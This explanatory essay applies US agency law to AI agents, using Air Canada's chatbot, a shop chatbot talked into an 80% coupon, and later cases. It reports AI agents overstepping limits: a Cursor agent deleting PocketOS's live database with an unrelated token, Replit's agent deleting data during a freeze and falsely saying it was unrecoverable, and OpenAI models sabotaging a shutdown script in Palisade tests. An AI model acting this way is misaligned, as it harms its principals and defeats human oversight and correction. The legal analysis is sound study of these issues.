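# Agency law as a limit on what AI agents may take and use: authority, mandate, accounts and self-dealing

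## What the law of agency asks of a human agent

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a bank teller who takes a deposit, a broker who sells land for an absent owner, or an employee who orders supplies on the company's account. All of them handle money, goods or access that belongs to somebody else. The law determines when an agent's acts bind the person the agent acts for, and what the two owe each other.

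Businesses and private users now give some of this work to AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that plans and acts using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Calling this software an "agent" does not make it one in law. Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that agency law helps identify the problems these systems raise, including how much discretion they have and whose interests they serve. He doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts so fast and whose decisions are so hard to interpret. Whether agency law could limit what an AI agent spends, takes or uses depends first on what it requires of a person.

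### The parties and the source of the rules

American agency law is mostly common law, which judges developed case by case, and no single statute contains it. The nearest thing to a code is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which sets out the common law of agency as a series of numbered rules. The American Law Institute (2025) writes its Restatements mainly for courts, and phrases them as a judge would announce the law in a given case, so that they keep some of the common law's flexibility to develop.

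A Restatement binds nobody on its own. Courts still tend to give it more weight than other secondary sources, according to Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements*, a library guide, because eminent scholars draft it. In agency law that weight seems to be especially large. Deborah DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits the three successive Restatements of 1933, 1958 and 2006 with drawing the states' rules together, and finds that even in the seven states with general agency statutes the outcomes often match the common law. (She was the Reporter for the third one, the scholar in charge of drafting it, so she is not a disinterested witness to its influence.)

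Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. It arises when one person, the principal, shows another, the legal agent, that he wants her to act on his behalf and under his control, and she agrees. "Fiduciary" means that she manages the principal's affairs and must do so for his benefit. A third party is anyone outside the relationship whom the legal agent deals with or affects.

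An agent must owe the principal a fiduciary duty and be subject to the principal's control. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot initiative were not the state's agents when they defended the measure in court. They owed California no fiduciary duty, and neither the state nor its citizens controlled how they ran the case. Agency does not require payment or a signed agreement. A clause denying agency does not prevent one from existing if the parties' actual dealings have the features of an agency.

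The agent must be a person or an organisation, and Daniel Kleinberger's treatise *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCS* (2011) expressly excludes machines and computer programs. Kleinberger also warns against asking simply whether X is Y's agent, and prefers to ask whether X is Y's agent for the purpose of some stated consequence. In his example from *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Mr Jaggers hands Pip £500 from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. Jaggers is the benefactor's agent for delivering money, but apparently not for receiving messages.

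An ordinary purchase can illustrate most of what follows. A company gives an employee a payment card with a $10,000 limit and tells her to buy 20 laptops for under $8,000. The company is the principal, the employee is its legal agent, and the shop that sells the laptops is the third party. Her mandate is the task and the limits on how she may carry it out.

### Authority

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, based on what the principal has said and shown her, she reasonably believes when she acts that he wants her to act that way. A wish he kept to himself does not give her authority.

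Kleinberger applies the same emphasis on outward signs to the creation of an agency, so a careless principal can create one by accident. Kleinberger's example is Henry II, who asked aloud whether nobody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons overheard him and killed the archbishop. On Kleinberger's reading, they acted as the king's agents even if Henry never meant it, because a reasonable listener could have taken his words as a request.

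No principal spells out every step, so § 2.02 extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call this extension implied authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, gives the example of an agent who must drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol at the principal's expense, since the package will not arrive otherwise, but may not sell the principal's house.

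In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it. Giving up the right to a trial was not part of estate planning, even though someone had to deal with the hospital's paperwork.

The buyer finds 20 laptops for $7,800 and pays another $150 to have them delivered. She has express authority to buy the laptops. Her instructions didn't mention delivery, but she has implied authority to pay for it because the laptops have to reach the office, the charge is modest, and the total of $7,950 is under the ceiling.

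If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, § 2.02 holds her to that meaning. For example, if she knows from earlier orders that the company always counts delivery towards the budget, she cannot spend $7,990 on laptops and treat the delivery charge as a separate item. If she does not know what the principal means, she must read the phrase as a reasonable person in her position would, given the context and her fiduciary duty. DeMott describes that duty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions, so the agent cannot choose whichever reading suits her best. Kolt, drawing on the Restatement and DeMott's work, adds that the agent sometimes has to go back and ask the principal.

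Authority can also end without any change to the instruction. Under § 3.09, it ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the buyer learns on the way to the shop that the company has cancelled the 20 new posts the laptops were for, she should check with the company before buying them.

Section 2.03 defines apparent authority as a power to affect the principal's legal relations that exists when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. It can exist without actual authority. Suppose the buyer ignores the number and price in her instructions and orders 25 laptops for $9,000. The shop doesn't know about those instructions. It sees an employee with a company card, an order of a normal size for a company, and a payment that goes through. The company must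 honour the purchase because it gave her the card. As DeMott explains, a principal's private limits have no effect against a third party to whom the principal has shown something different.

Apparent authority is limited by the requirement that the third party's belief trace back to the principal. A stranger who walks into the shop and claims to buy for the company does not bind it, however convincing he is, if the company did nothing to support the claim. But under § 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A company that tells its buyer on Monday to stop buying, but leaves her with a working card, may still have to pay for what she orders on Tuesday.

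Under § 4.01, a principal can later ratify an act that someone did on its behalf without authority, and the act then has the same effect as if it had been authorized from the start. The principal can ratify in words or by conduct from which others may reasonably infer consent. If the buyer had forwarded her instructions to the shop with the order for 25 machines, the shop would have known about the limit and could not reasonably have believed she had authority, so the company could refuse the order. But if the company knew how she came to order the machines, unpacked all 25 and put them to use, it would have ratified the purchase.

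### Duties over money, goods and information

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within her actual authority and to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Apparent authority is no defence to a breach of this duty. The company must pay the shop for the 25 laptops, but the buyer still breached her duty to the company by ordering them.

The duty of loyalty in § 8.01 covers everything connected with the agency, and the sections after it prohibit particular kinds of conduct. An agent may not acquire a material benefit from a third party through a transaction she conducts for the principal, or otherwise through her position (§ 8.02). She may not deal with the principal as the opposing party in a transaction, or on that party's behalf (§ 8.03). She may not use the principal's property or confidential information for her own purposes or a third party's (§ 8.05).

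So if the shop thanks the buyer for the order with a $300 voucher, she cannot keep it, because she got it by spending the company's money. It does not matter that $7,800 was a fair price, or that she would have chosen the same shop anyway. If she owned the shop, § 8.03 would apply as well. Lending the card to a friend for the weekend would breach § 8.05 even if she gained nothing, because that section bars her from using the company's property for a third party's purposes as well as her own.

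DeMott gives a financial example of the same problem. A commodities broker who receives a large customer order may be tempted to trade for his own account first, a practice known as front running. The customer's order may then move the price in his favour, and his own trade may already have moved it against the customer. Either way, he earns more from the relationship than the commission the customer agreed to pay.

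Most of these prohibitions do not apply if the principal validly consents. To obtain that consent under § 8.06, the agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts she knows or should know, and deal fairly with the principal. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The buyer could tell her manager about the voucher and ask to keep it. A contract term letting her accept anything from anyone would be a much weaker defence, because it does not specify a transaction or type of transaction.

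The parties can agree in advance that certain matters lie outside the agency. DeMott gives the example of an art auction house, which sells as the owner's agent. Its standard terms reserve the right to cancel a sale, even against the owner's wishes, if it believes in good faith that it may be liable to the purchaser, for instance because the catalogue names the wrong artist. According to DeMott, however, the parties cannot set up a relationship with every feature of agency and then disclaim the fiduciary duties.

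An agent must also keep the principal informed. Section 8.11 requires her to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that she knows or should know, if she knows that the principal would want them or if they are material to her duties. The principal usually cannot see how the work is going, so without this duty he would have little chance to use the control that § 1.01 gives him.

Under Section 8.12, unless the parties agree otherwise, the agent may not make the principal's property look like her own, may not mix it with anyone else's, and must "keep and render accounts" of what she receives and pays out for the principal. Courts applied versions of these rules long before 2006. In *Walker Land and Cattle Co. v. Daub*, the court quoted the corresponding section of the second Restatement and its comment, which calls for a record of the persons involved, the dates and the amounts, along with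 any receipts that business people customarily take. The standard is what is reasonable given local custom and the type of job. A buyer with a company card can meet it with an invoice for $7,800, another for $150 and a note about the voucher.

Statutes sometimes impose the same duty on employees. Under § 2861 of the California Labor Code, an employee must account for all transactions when the employer asks, as often as is reasonable. The employee must also, without being asked, promptly notify the employer of everything received on the employer's account.

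Poor records hurt the agent because the burden of proof shifts to him. The Nebraska Supreme Court (1937) held that once an agent admits receiving the principal's money or property, he must show that he disposed of it properly. If the company counts 19 laptops, the buyer has to explain where the twentieth went, and the company need not prove that she took it. The Arkansas courts applied this rule to the manager of a store with gross sales of about $397,997 between 1947 and 1953. Because he was in charge of the business, he had to keep accurate records of receipts and payments, but he had completely failed to do so.

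Mixing property is riskier still. In *Yates et al. v. Arden et al* (1838), the Circuit Court for the District of Columbia said that an agent who mixes the principal's goods with his own must be able to tell them apart, and if he cannot, all of them count as the principal's. If a buyer adds a laptop to the company's order, pays for it herself and keeps no record of which one is hers, it may count as the company's.

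### Remedies

The ordinary remedy for a breach is damages, which compensate the principal for its loss. But the company in the example paid a fair price for working laptops, so damages would give it nothing for the voucher. Fiduciary law therefore has a separate remedy based on the agent's gain. Tamar Frankel, in *Fiduciary duties*, traces it to equity, the part of English and American law that developed alongside the common law courts. She explains that fiduciaries must hand over ill-gotten profits even if the people who trusted them suffered no injury, so the buyer owes the company the $300.

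Lawyers call this disgorgement, and it applies to opportunities as well as gifts. In one of Kleinberger's examples, an agent who learns of a related business opportunity while working on a task for the principal, and takes it without telling him, must give up the profits.

*Agency Actions*, a chapter on suits against agents, also lists recovery of any fee the principal has paid the agent, though whether and how far this remedy applies depends on the facts. The principal can also cancel a contract that the agent made in her own interest, unless he has ratified it. An agent who goes over an agreed purchase price is liable for the excess. Under that rule, the buyer who spent $9,000 would owe her employer about $1,000, even though the shop keeps its money and the company has five more laptops than it asked for.

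### Useful and authorised

The buyer loses because the company gave her the card to buy 20 laptops for under $8,000, and she used it to buy 25 for $9,000. She would have a good argument if the test were whether the purchase would help the company. The 25 laptops cost $360 each, compared with $390 each for 20, and a growing company might well be glad of the spares.

She could do so because the card allowed it. Its limit was $10,000, at least $2,000 more than her instructions let her spend, and she could also have used it to buy flights or groceries. Frankel considers this gap between what an agent can do and what she may do a basic feature of every fiduciary relationship. In *Fiduciary Law*, a 1983 article that Kolt quotes, Frankel writes that a fiduciary is able to use delegated power for a wider range of purposes than she is permitted to. The principal gives the agent power so that she can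 serve him, but this inevitably makes it possible for her to serve herself or somebody else.

A careful company would lower the limit on the card, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Frankel explains that some services, such as holding a parcel, are easy to specify beforehand, but others depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. The principal has to describe those in general terms and leave the agent discretion. He could supervise everything she does, but he would then lose the benefit of delegating the work.

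She gives the example of handing someone $100 in the hope of gaining $5. Nobody would do this if there were a 50% chance that the other person would steal the money, because the expected loss from theft would be $50. The chance of theft has to fall below about 5% before the arrangement makes sense. Fiduciary duties are supposed to help reduce that chance, so that people can delegate without having to supervise everything.

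Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty*, disagree that fiduciary duties are special in this way. They treat them as ordinary contract terms with no moral footing of their own, which courts supply when it would cost too much to write everything down. In their view, a judge should fill the gaps with whatever the parties would have agreed to if bargaining cost nothing. This makes usefulness partly relevant again, since the parties would presumably agree to terms that leave them both better off. But Easterbrook and Fischel also hold that an actual agreement always prevails over an implied one. The buyer had an actual instruction, so she exceeded it on their theory as well as on Frankel's.

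Implied authority is a better objection to a sharp line between the useful and the authorised. The $150 for delivery was proper because it helped to get the job done. Usefulness can therefore justify a step that the principal left out, as long as the step stays within the principal's instructions, including any numbers in them. Some cases are unclear. If the buyer has a little under $50 left in her budget after paying for delivery and spends $45 on a set of cables, reasonable people could disagree about whether the cables are incidental to buying laptops.

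Agency law already has a sensible procedure for the 25 laptops. The company would want to know about the offer of a lower unit price, so under § 8.11 the buyer should report it. The company can then decide whether to raise the budget, and if it does, the same purchase from the same shop is within her authority.

The distinction matters to people who worry about AI agents acquiring more money, computing power or access than a task needs, because more of these things would help with almost any goal. Kolt notes that researchers already test whether AI agents can acquire resources on their own, for instance by creating a Bitcoin wallet. A test of usefulness would permit most such acquisitions, but a rule that confines the agent to what its principal granted for the task would not permit more each time the agent found a new use for something within its reach.

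## Air Canada's chatbot and apparent authority

Apparent authority can make a company pay for an order that its purchasing agent had no permission to place. Lawyers asking whether the doctrine also covers software often begin with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer without considering apparent authority.

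### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the reply included a link to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

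Moffatt paid $794.98 (all sums are Canadian) for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, a phrase that later accounts often attribute to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would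 hardly have worked for a human employee either, since a company is generally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which someone carelessly gives false information to a person they owe a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another, and would not have paid full fare to fly at the last minute. The airline also pointed to the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy.

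He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, but the decision uses $1,630.36, so an addition error seems to have cost Moffatt $10.) Business Law Today points out that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court.

### What apparent authority would add

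A misrepresentation claim compensates the customer for what the false information cost. If a chatbot had apparent authority to make a deal, the company would have to honour it, whether or not the company had been careless. Moffatt would have received roughly the same amount either way, because the loss equalled the promised refund.

Misrepresentation and apparent authority can lead to very different remedies. Anastasia Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose owner described the problem on Reddit in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour getting the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then larger ones, until it generated a coupon code for 80% off. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer still placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order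 and refunded the deposit. A misrepresentation claim would be worth almost nothing because the customer had lost little or no money. If the chatbot had apparent authority to offer the discount, the shop would have to sell the goods at a fifth of their price.

Apparent authority under § 2.03 of the Restatement requires something the business itself said or did. Hinojosa points to the branded chat window and the official customer-service role, which suggest that the chatbot can explain the shop's policies. It is less clear that they suggest it can bargain over prices. The coupon code does not help the customer, because it came from the chatbot. A chatbot's assurance that a discount is valid should count for no more than a human agent's own claim to have authority.

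The customer's belief in the chatbot's authority must also have been reasonable. Hinojosa argues that companies should honour their chatbots' promises, since customers cannot check which ones the company has authorised. Her argument is persuasive for someone like Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer. It is much weaker for a customer who spent an hour getting the chatbot to offer an 80% discount and then saw the checkout reject the code. Hinojosa concedes that this customer's conduct makes the case easier to resolve.

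She also thinks that a boilerplate disclaimer should not free a company from liability. Under § 2.03 the wording and placement of a disclaimer ought to matter, because it is part of what the principal shows the customer. A line beside the chat window stating that only staff can approve discounts would make it hard for a customer to believe that the chatbot can. A customer learns very little about who sets the prices from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

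### Two later rulings

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has ruled on a case in which an AI app made an actual promise. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. When he objected, the app repeated the mistake and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer proved incorrect. He sued the app's provider for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed.

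The Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's report on the case, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), gives the court's four reasons for holding that the offer did not bind the provider. First, an AI is not a person in civil law, so it cannot be anyone's agent, representative or messenger. Second, the provider had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions. Third, neither common understanding nor business custom yet gave the user reasonable grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, there was no evidence that the provider had ever outwardly shown that it was willing to be bound by what the model generated.

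The court applied Chinese rules on declarations of intent, but its last two reasons are close to the American requirements of a reasonable belief and a manifestation by the principal. An American court would probably reach the same outcome on those two points, because the user had already caught the app in an error when the offer appeared, and nothing about a general question-answering service suggests that it can commit its provider to paying compensation. Air Canada's chatbot, by contrast, answered questions about Air Canada's own refunds.

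In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled on a case that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had brought against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company. The chatbot on Aesthetify's website had falsely described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The court replied that the chatbot was only a technical means for the company to communicate with customers, and that the company had enough control over it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

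This was an unfair-competition case, so the judges did not have to decide whether a chatbot's promise creates a contract. They allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the ruling and *Moffatt* together as a sign that courts will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's site. The law firm had found no similar American decision by mid-June 2026. It notes that a California statute, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still contest causation and foreseeability.

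### One entity or two

Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, has since described AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* as instrumentalities, meaning tools whose acts are the acts of whoever uses them, rather than as legal agents. But she thinks apparent authority could still supply "anchor points for liability" when a company holds such a tool out to the public. Customers cannot see the software's instructions or tell whether it is following them.

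Eliza Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reviews DeMott's article and agrees with most of it, but makes two objections to this part. First, if the software is a tool, the company that uses it is already liable, so apparent authority is redundant. Second, the doctrine assumes that the customer perceives two entities, a principal and somebody acting for it. Mik doubts that anyone who used a shopping bot on Amazon's site would distinguish the bot from Amazon. She notes that the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not distinguish the chatbot from Air Canada either.

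Mik seems to be right about a company's own website. Rivers needed no theory of authority to hold Air Canada to the contents of its site, and the court in Hamm also decided its case without one. Mik's second objection has less force when the software buys things. A shop that receives an order from an AI agent using a company's account may know that the company and its software are separate, and may want to know whether the company will honor the order.

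Calling the software a tool also doesn't settle how much its user is responsible for. If a company were responsible for every output, the British shop would owe its customer the 80% discount. Contract law avoids that result without agency law, because a buyer generally cannot accept an offer that he knows, or should know, is a mistake. Apparent authority avoids it by requiring a reasonable belief in the agent's authority. Both rules will usually give the same result, which supports Mik's charge of redundancy but also means that little is lost by using DeMott's test.

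American legislation on electronic contracts leans towards the tool view. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that nearly every state has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Under § 14, parties can form a contract through two such programs even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A person can also form a contract by dealing with a program. The drafters' commentary describes the program as a tool of the person who uses it.

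So a company cannot escape a purchase merely because no employee saw the order. But § 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law and does not cover what happens when a program exceeds its user's instructions. Apparent authority is hard to apply when both sides use software, as Mik also observes, because the seller's program has no beliefs. A court would presumably have to ask what the business that set up the program could reasonably assume about incoming orders.

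### An AI agent with the company card

Suppose the company from the earlier example gives the laptop order to an AI agent, which spends $9,000 on 25 machines. That is over its private $8,000 budget but within the card's $10,000 limit. The company will almost certainly have to pay despite the private budget. If the AI agent is a tool, the company placed the order itself. If a court applies apparent authority instead, the company is bound because it handed over the card, just as it was with the human buyer.

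Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* why the law protects the third party here. If principals could always fall back on their private instructions, they would keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. The company could wait to see whether laptop prices rose or fell before deciding whether to object that its AI agent had exceeded the budget. The company is also the only party that knows both the budget and the card limit, so it can prevent the mismatch far more easily than the shop can.

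The employee who overspent owed the company about $1,000, but an AI agent has no money and owes nothing, so the company bears the excess unless it can recover it from the software's provider. Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. The shop also loses some protection. A human agent who hides that she is buying for somebody else becomes a party to the contract, and the seller can hold her to it, but software cannot take on that liability.

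Mistakes of this kind already happen. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* column from February 2025 in which OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that uses websites, spent $31 of the columnist's money on a dozen eggs. They also mention a founder who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers, and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. The law is less certain for private shoppers. A law firm writing on Mondaq considers it unsettled when a consumer's AI agent binds its user, and expects the answer to depend on what authority the consumer delegated, how they set up the software, and what confirmations it required.

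A principal that may have to pay for such orders has good reason to make its outward signals match its private limits. The company could lower the card limit to $8,000, so that the payment for 25 laptops would fail. It could also tell the shop that any order above that amount needs a manager's confirmation. The limit would then protect the company, which it could not do while it was only a private instruction.

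Apparent authority does not restrain the AI agent itself. Desai and Riedl point out that software does not weigh the threat of liability as a person does, so the doctrine puts pressure only on the people who deploy it, and they become liable after the money has been spent. The doctrine is also of little use when an AI agent copies files or uses up computing time without dealing with anyone, because no third party has relied on its authority. A lower card limit would not stop the AI agent from spending $7,990 on office chairs, and the company would have to pay for them.

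## The PocketOS deletion and implied authority

Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Disputes between an agent and its principal depend on actual authority, and the hardest ones concern steps that the principal's instructions did not mention. In April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS, a small American software company, deleted the company's live database during a routine job on a test system. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and it used a credential that PocketOS had created for another purpose.

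### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, looked for another way in, and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API token works like a password that lets one program send commands to another. The agent used it to send Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, a single command to delete a storage volume.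 The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and deleting it took nine seconds.

PocketOS's backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

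Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS therefore lost a weekend of normal business and a great deal of work, but apparently lost no data permanently, which Crane did not yet know when he wrote his post.

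Neither Crane nor Railway disputes that the token could reach far more than PocketOS's web domains, but they disagree about why. Crane had created it to add and remove domains. He says that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway had no way to create a weaker one. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered several kinds of token, from one that opens a user's whole account to one limited to a single environment in a single project. But he admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

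Afterwards Crane asked the AI agent why it had deleted the volume. It generated a list of the rules it had broken. According to the same response, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this response and so is not wholly reliable. The warning is fair, because a language model that receives an accusing question may well produce a contrite answer whether or not that answer matches what led to the command. Railway independently confirms the token, the command and the deletion. Leib's article says that ABC News had asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and includes no reply from either.

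### Applying § 2.02

The easiest way to apply Section 2.02 to these facts is to imagine a newly hired human engineer with the same instructions, files and token as the AI agent. Her authority would begin with what PocketOS had told and shown her.

PocketOS had given the AI agent a routine task in staging. Crane does not describe the task further, but he and Railway agree that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent also had standing rules. One, as quoted in its explanation, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Another, apparently written in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. Crane says the rules in the explanation are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions to the model and with PocketOS's own rules for the project.

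PocketOS arguably also signaled permission by leaving a working token where the engineer could find it, since programmers do keep credentials in files so that their tools can use them. An engineer whose job was to publish a new version of the staging site would be right to use the token in that site's own configuration file. But this token was in an unrelated file, and PocketOS had made it for managing domains. Crane doesn't say whether anything in the file revealed that purpose. If nothing did, finding the token gave the engineer no evidence that her employer wanted her to use it for anything.

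She could still have had implied authority if deleting the volume was necessary or incidental to her task. Under the Restatement's official comment on § 2.02, a principal who wants something done presumably wants the agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". According to the American Law Institute (2018), a federal appeals court quoted this comment in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*. The case was about whether homeowners had to accept terms printed on shingle packages that their roofers had opened, as roofers ordinarily do.

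The ordinary way to fix a credential mismatch is to correct the credential or ask someone for the right one. Deleting a volume might conceivably have cleared the error, but it was plainly unnecessary, and few programmers would call it usual.

The engineer's best argument is that she thought she was deleting test data. Programmers treat test environments as disposable and often wipe and rebuild one that misbehaves. If the volume had held only test data, deleting it might well have been incidental to her work. Section 2.02 judges her by what she reasonably understood when she acted, so a mistake about the contents would not automatically defeat her authority. If Railway's own screen had labelled the volume "staging", for example, she would have a strong case. The AI agent had much weaker grounds, since by its own explanation it guessed when it could have looked up the volume or read Railway's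 documentation.

Under § 2.02, the engineer could not reasonably read the rule about git as covering only git commands. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. But its examples include a forced overwrite of shared code, which can destroy other people's work. An employer who wants her to ask before doing that surely also wants her to ask before deleting a database, which is usually harder to replace.

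The stakes also affect when she must stop and ask. Suppose she is 95% sure that the volume holds only test data, asking would take ten minutes, and the company would lose 500 hours of work if she deleted the live database. Going ahead without asking has an expected loss of 25 hours. If the company could undo the deletion in an hour, the expected loss would fall to three minutes, and she could sensibly go ahead. On Railway, a person who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

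The engineer had no actual authority to delete the volume. No employer wants to be asked about every step, but this one was unusual and irreversible, and it depended on a fact she had not checked. By deleting the volume, she breached her duty under § 8.09 to act only within her authority. She did not breach the duty of loyalty, because she was trying to finish the company's work and had no purpose of her own. An agent can do serious damage by exceeding its authority even when it has no conflict of interest.

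### What the token proved

Programmers and lawyers use "authorised" differently. To a programmer, a request is authorised if the system's settings permit whoever holds the credential to make it. Abdelwahab describes Railway's API as working this way: it runs a command once a user or program authenticates and sends it. The system treated the AI agent's request as it would have treated one from PocketOS's own deployment scripts.

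Under agency law, whether the agent had authority to delete the database depends on PocketOS's wishes as the agent reasonably understood them. Railway could tell from the token that the request came from somebody with access to PocketOS's account, but not that PocketOS wanted its database deleted. Similarly, an office cleaner may have a key to every room, including the one where the company keeps its cash, but everyone understands that she has it to clean.

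PocketOS would probably have had trouble using this distinction against Railway. PocketOS had created the token, and Railway had received a valid request that looked like any other. If a human engineer had sent the request, Railway could have argued that she had apparent authority, just as the laptop shop could when the buyer used the company card. The question became less pressing once Railway restored the data.

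The deletion could also have harmed someone outside the company. Under § 7.07 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of her employment. Her act falls outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The engineer was trying to do her job, so PocketOS could be liable to others for a deletion it never authorised. An AI agent is not an employee, but a company should expect a similar result if it tries to avoid liability by showing that its AI agent went beyond its instructions.

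### Breaking an express instruction

Landymore compares the PocketOS deletion with one from the summer of 2025, when Replit's AI agent wiped the database of Jason Lemkin, a software founder who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin said that he had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, and that it deleted the live database anyway. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly.

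If Lemkin's account is right, the AI agent had no implied authority under § 2.02 to make the deletion, because implied authority fills gaps in a principal's instructions and a freeze on all changes leaves no gap. A human agent who did the same would have breached her duty under § 8.09 to comply with lawful instructions, even if she thought the deletion would help.

The PocketOS case is less clear-cut than Lemkin's. The AI agent broke the git rule on any sensible reading, but that conclusion depends on interpreting the rule. PocketOS could have added a line about storage volumes, which might have helped. Lemkin had already given the instruction that should have prevented his loss, so he had little to gain from writing another.

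Crane describes a similar failure in Cursor from December 2025. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the AI agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor team member publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the AI agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Part of the fault therefore lay in ordinary software around the model.

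Incidents like these do not show how often AI agents disregard an instruction, because people rarely post about agents that comply. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, tested this directly in May 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and told them beforehand to allow a shutdown if they received a shutdown message. After the third problem, a notice warned that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut the machine down.

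Most of the models complied, including those from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the script. In 100 runs each, codex-mini did so 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. When Palisade left out the instruction to allow shutdown, all three sabotaged the script more often. Two models that had previously complied also sabotaged it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine.

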